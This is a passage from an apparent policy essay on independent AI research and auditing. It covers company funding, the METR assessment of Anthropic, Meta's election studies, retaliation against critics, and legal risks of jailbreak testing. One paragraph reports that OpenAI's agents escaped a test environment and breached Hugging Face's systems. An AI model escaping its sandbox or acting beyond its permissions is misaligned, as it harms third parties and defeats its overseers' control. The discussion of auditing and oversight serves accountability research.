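In the first example, the number of users would have to triple before the repair did more harm than good. This is very unlikely for a product that hundreds of millions of people already use, most of whom have never heard of the flaw. If the chatbot's benefits outweigh its remaining harms, h is negative and no amount of growth would make the repair harmful. In the second example, growth of just over 10% would make the repair harmful. That is plausible if city councils have been refusing to buy the system because of its errors.

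No study has measured g for any AI product. The history of Gender Shades doesn't establish its value either, because it is impossible to know how many police forces would have bought a less accurate version before Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales.

Defenders of repair reply that people are being harmed now. A teenager who gets dangerous advice tonight has not agreed to be used as leverage in a campaign against the company, and the campaign may fail. This is a strong reply in the case of the chatbot, but it depends on the company acting on the help it receives. Schoene and Canca offered help and got automatic acknowledgements, which didn't protect users or give the companies any legitimacy.

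The reply is weaker when a product's purpose is the problem, and the researcher then has to ask whom each flaw hurts. Suppose an app makes fake nude pictures of real people without their consent. If a researcher discovers that it fails on some kinds of photograph, the failure protects the people in them, and reporting it would directly increase the number of victims. But if the researcher finds that anyone on the internet can open the app's stored pictures, reporting the leak protects the victims from further harm and is unlikely to attract many new customers.

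Some critics object to companion apps altogether, at least for minors. Removing the manipulative farewells might make an app look more respectable, but the farewells exist to keep people talking, so removing them would probably reduce use and make g negative. The objection to repair therefore mostly fails here, and the difficulty is that the company would lose by agreeing to the change.

The objection also applies more to endorsements than to bug reports, because a university's name on a product page is advertising, while few customers know or care that a researcher privately reported a flaw. A researcher who worries about legitimising a company can send it the report, publish the finding and refuse any joint announcement.

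### How academic incentives differ from those of advocacy groups

Academics answer to reviewers, employers and colleagues, while advocacy groups need donors, press attention and political results. These differences should lead them to make different choices, though the evidence for most of these effects is thin.

| Incentive | Likely effect on academics | Contrast with advocacy groups | Evidence |
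|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Results are harder to dismiss but slower to appear | Can publish when a vote or hearing is near | Mostly reasoning |
| Publication credit | New findings pay better than repairs, re-tests or secret reports | Can also claim credit for a repair or a law | One founder's account, and the scarcity of re-tests |
| Students' careers | Supervisors may avoid angering future employers | Staff depend less on jobs at AI companies | Data on first jobs, none on softened findings |
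| Company access | Teams may choose milder topics | Tests often need only ordinary accounts | Informal discussions among researchers |
| University lawyers | May delay risky work, or defend it | Often have to find their own lawyers | Mostly reasoning |

Peer review seems to matter less in this field than its reputation suggests. OpenAI's researchers published their follow-up to *Emergent Misalignment* about seven months before the original finding appeared in *Nature*. They could repeat the experiment themselves, which told them more than a reviewer's approval would have. Review may be more valuable for studies that depend on clinical judgement, because a company can easily dispute their findings and can't settle the dispute by rerunning code.

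The need to publish pushes academics away from the most secretive forms of cooperation. A doctoral student who spends a year in a bounty programme under an NDA may have nothing to put in a thesis. The pressure to publish also discourages follow-up, since a paper showing that a company fixed a known flaw is unlikely to impress a hiring committee. That may partly explain why so few people repeat a named audit. Gebru complained more broadly to The Washington Post that academics have to publish on a gruelling schedule and that the people harmed by AI get no reward for drawing attention to the harm.

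Career concerns could, however, discourage students from publicly criticising AI companies, which may be their future employers. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 70% of new American doctoral graduates in AI went to work in industry by 2020, compared with about 21% in 2004. But companies also hire people who are good at finding flaws, so a well-known jailbreak paper could just as easily lead to a job offer. The employment figures alone can't show which effect is stronger.

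The evidence on access is a little more direct. Longpre and colleagues heard from other researchers that some chose less offensive or dangerous tests because they were unsure how companies would react. Those consulted also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. The sample may understate the problem because it left out people who had given up on such research, but it also consisted of people asking for better access, who had some reason to emphasise the obstacles. Klyman and colleagues add that much of the published research comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess. If that is right, published research gives a rather favourable picture of how companies treat outsiders.

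University lawyers are the least studied influence on academic centres. A cautious legal office could stop a project that breaks a company's terms of service, and nobody outside the university would hear about it. A more confident office could defend a researcher whom a company threatens, which a small advocacy group may not be able to afford. A company's safe harbor would make it easier for a cautious office to approve the work, because the university could point to a written promise.

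## What each strategy costs in money, access and legal risk

Researchers who cooperate with a company may come to depend on its money or data, while those who criticise it may lose their accounts or need a lawyer. Records of funding, contracts and court cases show both kinds of risk, but some risks are much better documented than others.

### What company money does to results

Company funding can change a study's result, change which questions researchers study, or lead them to leave a finding unpublished. These effects need separate evidence, because other researchers can test a published result by repeating the study but can't repeat a study they don't know about.

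Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to results because most clinical trials name their sponsors. In 2012 Cochrane, which pools medical studies, combined 48 comparisons of industry-funded and independent research. Industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that its results were much the same.

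The 2012 review found that the conclusions of industry-funded trials more often went beyond the data, but it did not find that their methods were more prone to bias. Some of the difference may be harmless, since companies tend to fund large trials of drugs that already look promising. The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, six did not find it.

Partly independent funding may make results less likely to favour the sponsor. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials paid for entirely by industry and 80.1% of trials that also had other funders.

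The best evidence on unpublished findings comes from Turner and colleagues (2008), who compared journal articles on antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had records of 74 trials and considered 38 positive. Journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as failures. Someone reading only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

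A company that pays for a test of its own chatbot has the same interest in the result as a drug maker that pays for a trial of its own drug. But other researchers can repeat many chatbot tests in days with ordinary accounts, so slanted results are easier to catch than in medicine. Researchers are much less likely to notice that a result was never published, because no regulator keeps a record of every test started. The medical figures may not apply to more exploratory work. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that much less is known about how funding affects research outside clinical trials.

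### Industry ties and the choice of question

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Among computer science professors with traceable funding at four leading universities, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper argues that such money can influence which questions scientists ask and help companies find sympathetic academics. Its figures don't show whether the money changed any findings.

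*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A paper counted as tied to industry if an author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees. By this measure, 49% of the papers had ties, but a reader could have discovered a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules would have required them to declare.

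Most authors had no industry ties. The top 10% accounted for 79% of the years of industry support, and authors who published often in these journals almost always had such ties. This may be because companies choose successful researchers, because company data makes researchers successful, or both.

The ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines, and rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove money caused this pattern. Researchers who already study individual choices may just find it easier to work with a platform. Either way, readers of the published research learn more about users than about the product.

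Something similar may be happening in AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on pre-release work such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. They had published little on persuasive or addictive features. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas's team found in companion apps belong to this neglected area, and a company that profits from longer conversations is unlikely to fund a study of them.

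Broad measures of "ties" group weak conflicts of interest with strong ones. A co-author who once worked with a Microsoft employee on an unrelated subject has much less reason to be lenient than a group whose budget depends on the company it rates. So the Youth AI Safety Institute's funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation deserves more scrutiny than most of the ties in Bak-Coleman's sample. But readers can only judge ties they know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a prominent paper on AI regulation for leaving out company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta.

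### What METR could say about Anthropic

Some partners take no fee but still depend on the company for information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

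In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its own research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

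METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A critic without access could hardly have established this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

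To get this access, METR gave up some control over which evidence it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

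Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. But an outsider needs the same details to check METR's conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September, before the assessment appeared, that this kind of opacity is especially harmful in a young field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, so other scientists need to see the evidence to improve the methods. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

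Earlier reviews suggest that Anthropic tolerates criticism from METR. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. METR found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto another review in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

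These cases suggest that researchers with access to a company's models do not always stay silent about the problems they find. However, the cases involve one unusually well-known evaluator and one company that had publicly promised outside scrutiny. A less established group might soften its findings to keep its access, and readers could not tell this from its published report.

### Meta's election studies

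Meta made a similar arrangement with academics to study the 2020 US election. A team led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker designed experiments that changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. They had the final say over the text of their papers, but only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, replacing the usual feed with a chronological one for three months did not significantly change users' political polarisation.

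Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project from the start as its independent rapporteur. Wagner considered the studies rigorous, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics could ask anything, but they often depended on Meta's staff to know what was worth asking, because the staff knew what data existed and how the systems worked.

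In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned the experiment in *Science*. They reported that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary algorithm around the election, and that the share of misinformation people saw had dropped by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Its result could be accurate for those months and still be weak evidence about Facebook at other times.

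METR and the election researchers controlled their conclusions but depended on raw evidence that the company controlled. The election researchers were in a better position afterwards because other approved researchers could apply to analyse the project's data. Companies can also withdraw access. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a tool that fewer of them were eligible to use.

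### When inside access is worth its price

Not every study needs it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings each could see, how many questions it could ask and how large it was. They tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
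| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detecting lies | Four large language models | A first step into the internal layers, with little gain from going deeper |

The first two tasks used simple models that the team built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Still, the results suggest that researchers lose little by refusing a partnership if they study bias, but a lot if they suspect a company of manipulating its model's answers. They also suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could sometimes compromise by offering more free queries.

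Researchers without inside access can't answer some questions, such as why an incident happened. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the only external investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

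#### Proposals to protect auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors get deep access to confidential information, as financial auditors do, under rules that companies can't negotiate case by case. They recommend:

- **Disclosure.** Auditors would have to reveal any financial relationship with the company.
- **Standard terms.** A company could not shop around for an auditor who accepts weaker conditions.
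- **Cooling-off periods.** People would have to wait before moving from auditing to industry, or the other way.
- **Other ways of paying.** Auditors would depend less on fees from the companies they audit.
- **A supervisor.** A non-profit body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. That would partly solve the problem with METR's assessment, because someone with the power to act could read the evidence that competitors shouldn't see. The paper also calls for safe harbors, which would protect some researchers who have no contract with a company.

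In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working at two companies at once.

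Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. These new evaluators have the least reputation to protect them. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose large cuts to them.

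Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, and has admitted that such work should not be funded this way. Until someone else pays, a company that wants independent evaluators must choose between volunteers, groups with philanthropic money such as METR, and contractors with an obvious conflict of interest.

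### What happened to four groups of critics

#### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which cut off their access to its ad archive and CrowdTangle.

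Facebook said that the add-on broke its rules on automated data collection and collected information about people who had not consented. It also cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the Commission publicly replied that the order did not bar good-faith research. Facebook had reason to be cautious, since the order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested millions of users' data. But the Ad Observatory's volunteers had chosen to share what they saw, and the project could keep collecting data from them because the add-on did not need the researchers' accounts.

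#### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued CCDH in July 2023 after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of its terms and used another organisation's login to get data from an analytics service. It also said that misleading reports had scared off advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. California law allows early dismissal of lawsuits that target speech on public issues, which probably saved CCDH a lot of money. Even so, the dismissal took nearly eight months, and a group in a state without such a law could have faced years of litigation.

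#### The US government and CCDH's head

In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa measures against five Europeans, including CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring American views. Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident with an American family, sued. Within two days of the announcement, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

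The government's reason was pressure on social media companies, not tests of AI models. But CCDH does both kinds of work, and a researcher from abroad can't easily separate the two. Losing the right to live in a country is far more serious than losing an account, and a company's safe harbor doesn't protect against it.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode AI, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its conversion from a non-profit. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the critics.

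This was a reasonable question for some of them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about a California AI safety law, which had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

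Small groups may not be able to afford the legal help needed to answer a subpoena, even though a subpoena doesn't accuse them of anything. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover the group after a subpoena. That could hurt a small organisation more than the subpoena itself.

The groups in these four cases had threatened a company's advertising revenue or political plans, or had angered a government, and none of the cases began with a report of a flaw in an AI model. This suggests that an academic who publishes failure rates for several chatbots faces less danger than an organisation that campaigns against one company. Amazon, for example, attacked the methods of Raji and Buolamwini's face-analysis audit but did not sue them.

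### Which laws a tester might break

Most of the legal risk comes from how a researcher tests a product, not from publication. A researcher who breaks a company's terms during testing has still broken them if they report the flaw privately, although the company may be less inclined to act on the breach than if they had gone to the press.

Terms of service are a contract. A company that thinks a user has broken them can close the account and, in principle, sue for damages. Companies usually close the account, which is much cheaper than suing. Researchers accepted into a bug bounty have permission to test, but they often have to sign an NDA to get it.

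**The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** prohibits unauthorised access to computers and allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not violate the act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling makes it harder to treat a jailbreak from an ordinary account as a computer crime, but the court left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised. A researcher who opens a new account under another name after a ban has a weaker defence.

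In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover a study of a model's bias or the advice it gives people in crisis, since neither is clearly "security" research.

**Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act** bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software and training data can be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a company might call a safeguard such a measure. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one covering tests of generative AI for bias and other flaws, and Longpre and other academics supported the request.

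The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The office recognised the value of the research but found that the obstacles researchers had described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came from the companies' control over their platforms and not from section 1201. It also found that the researchers hadn't shown that common testing methods would violate the section.

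This was not a finding that jailbreak research is illegal, and the reasoning, if anything, gives researchers an argument that section 1201 doesn't apply to most of their work. But a university lawyer who has to approve a project would find an exemption more useful than an argument. Companies could have kept closing researchers' accounts even with an exemption.

### Why nobody knows how common retaliation is

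Famous cases can't show how often companies punish critics. Researchers publish many unflattering tests of AI models every year, and most have no reported legal consequences. But when a researcher drops a project after receiving a threatening letter, the threat may never become public, particularly if the two sides settle. Large organisations with lawyers have the resources to publicise a threat, so the public record may overrepresent those best able to resist.

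Research that nobody begins is even harder to count. A student may choose a safer thesis topic after reading about the Ad Observatory, or a small group may stop studying a company because it can't get insurance. They may have overestimated the danger, in which case publicity about retaliation has deterred more research than the retaliation itself.

Researchers who give up for lack of money or access are also hard to count. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests registering studies before they start, along with ethics board review, so that outsiders can see how much company research goes unpublished. The register could also record why independent researchers abandoned a study, such as a legal threat, a closed account or a lack of results. It would still miss everyone who gave up before registering. Finding them would require asking researchers who have never tested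 a commercial model whether they had wanted to.
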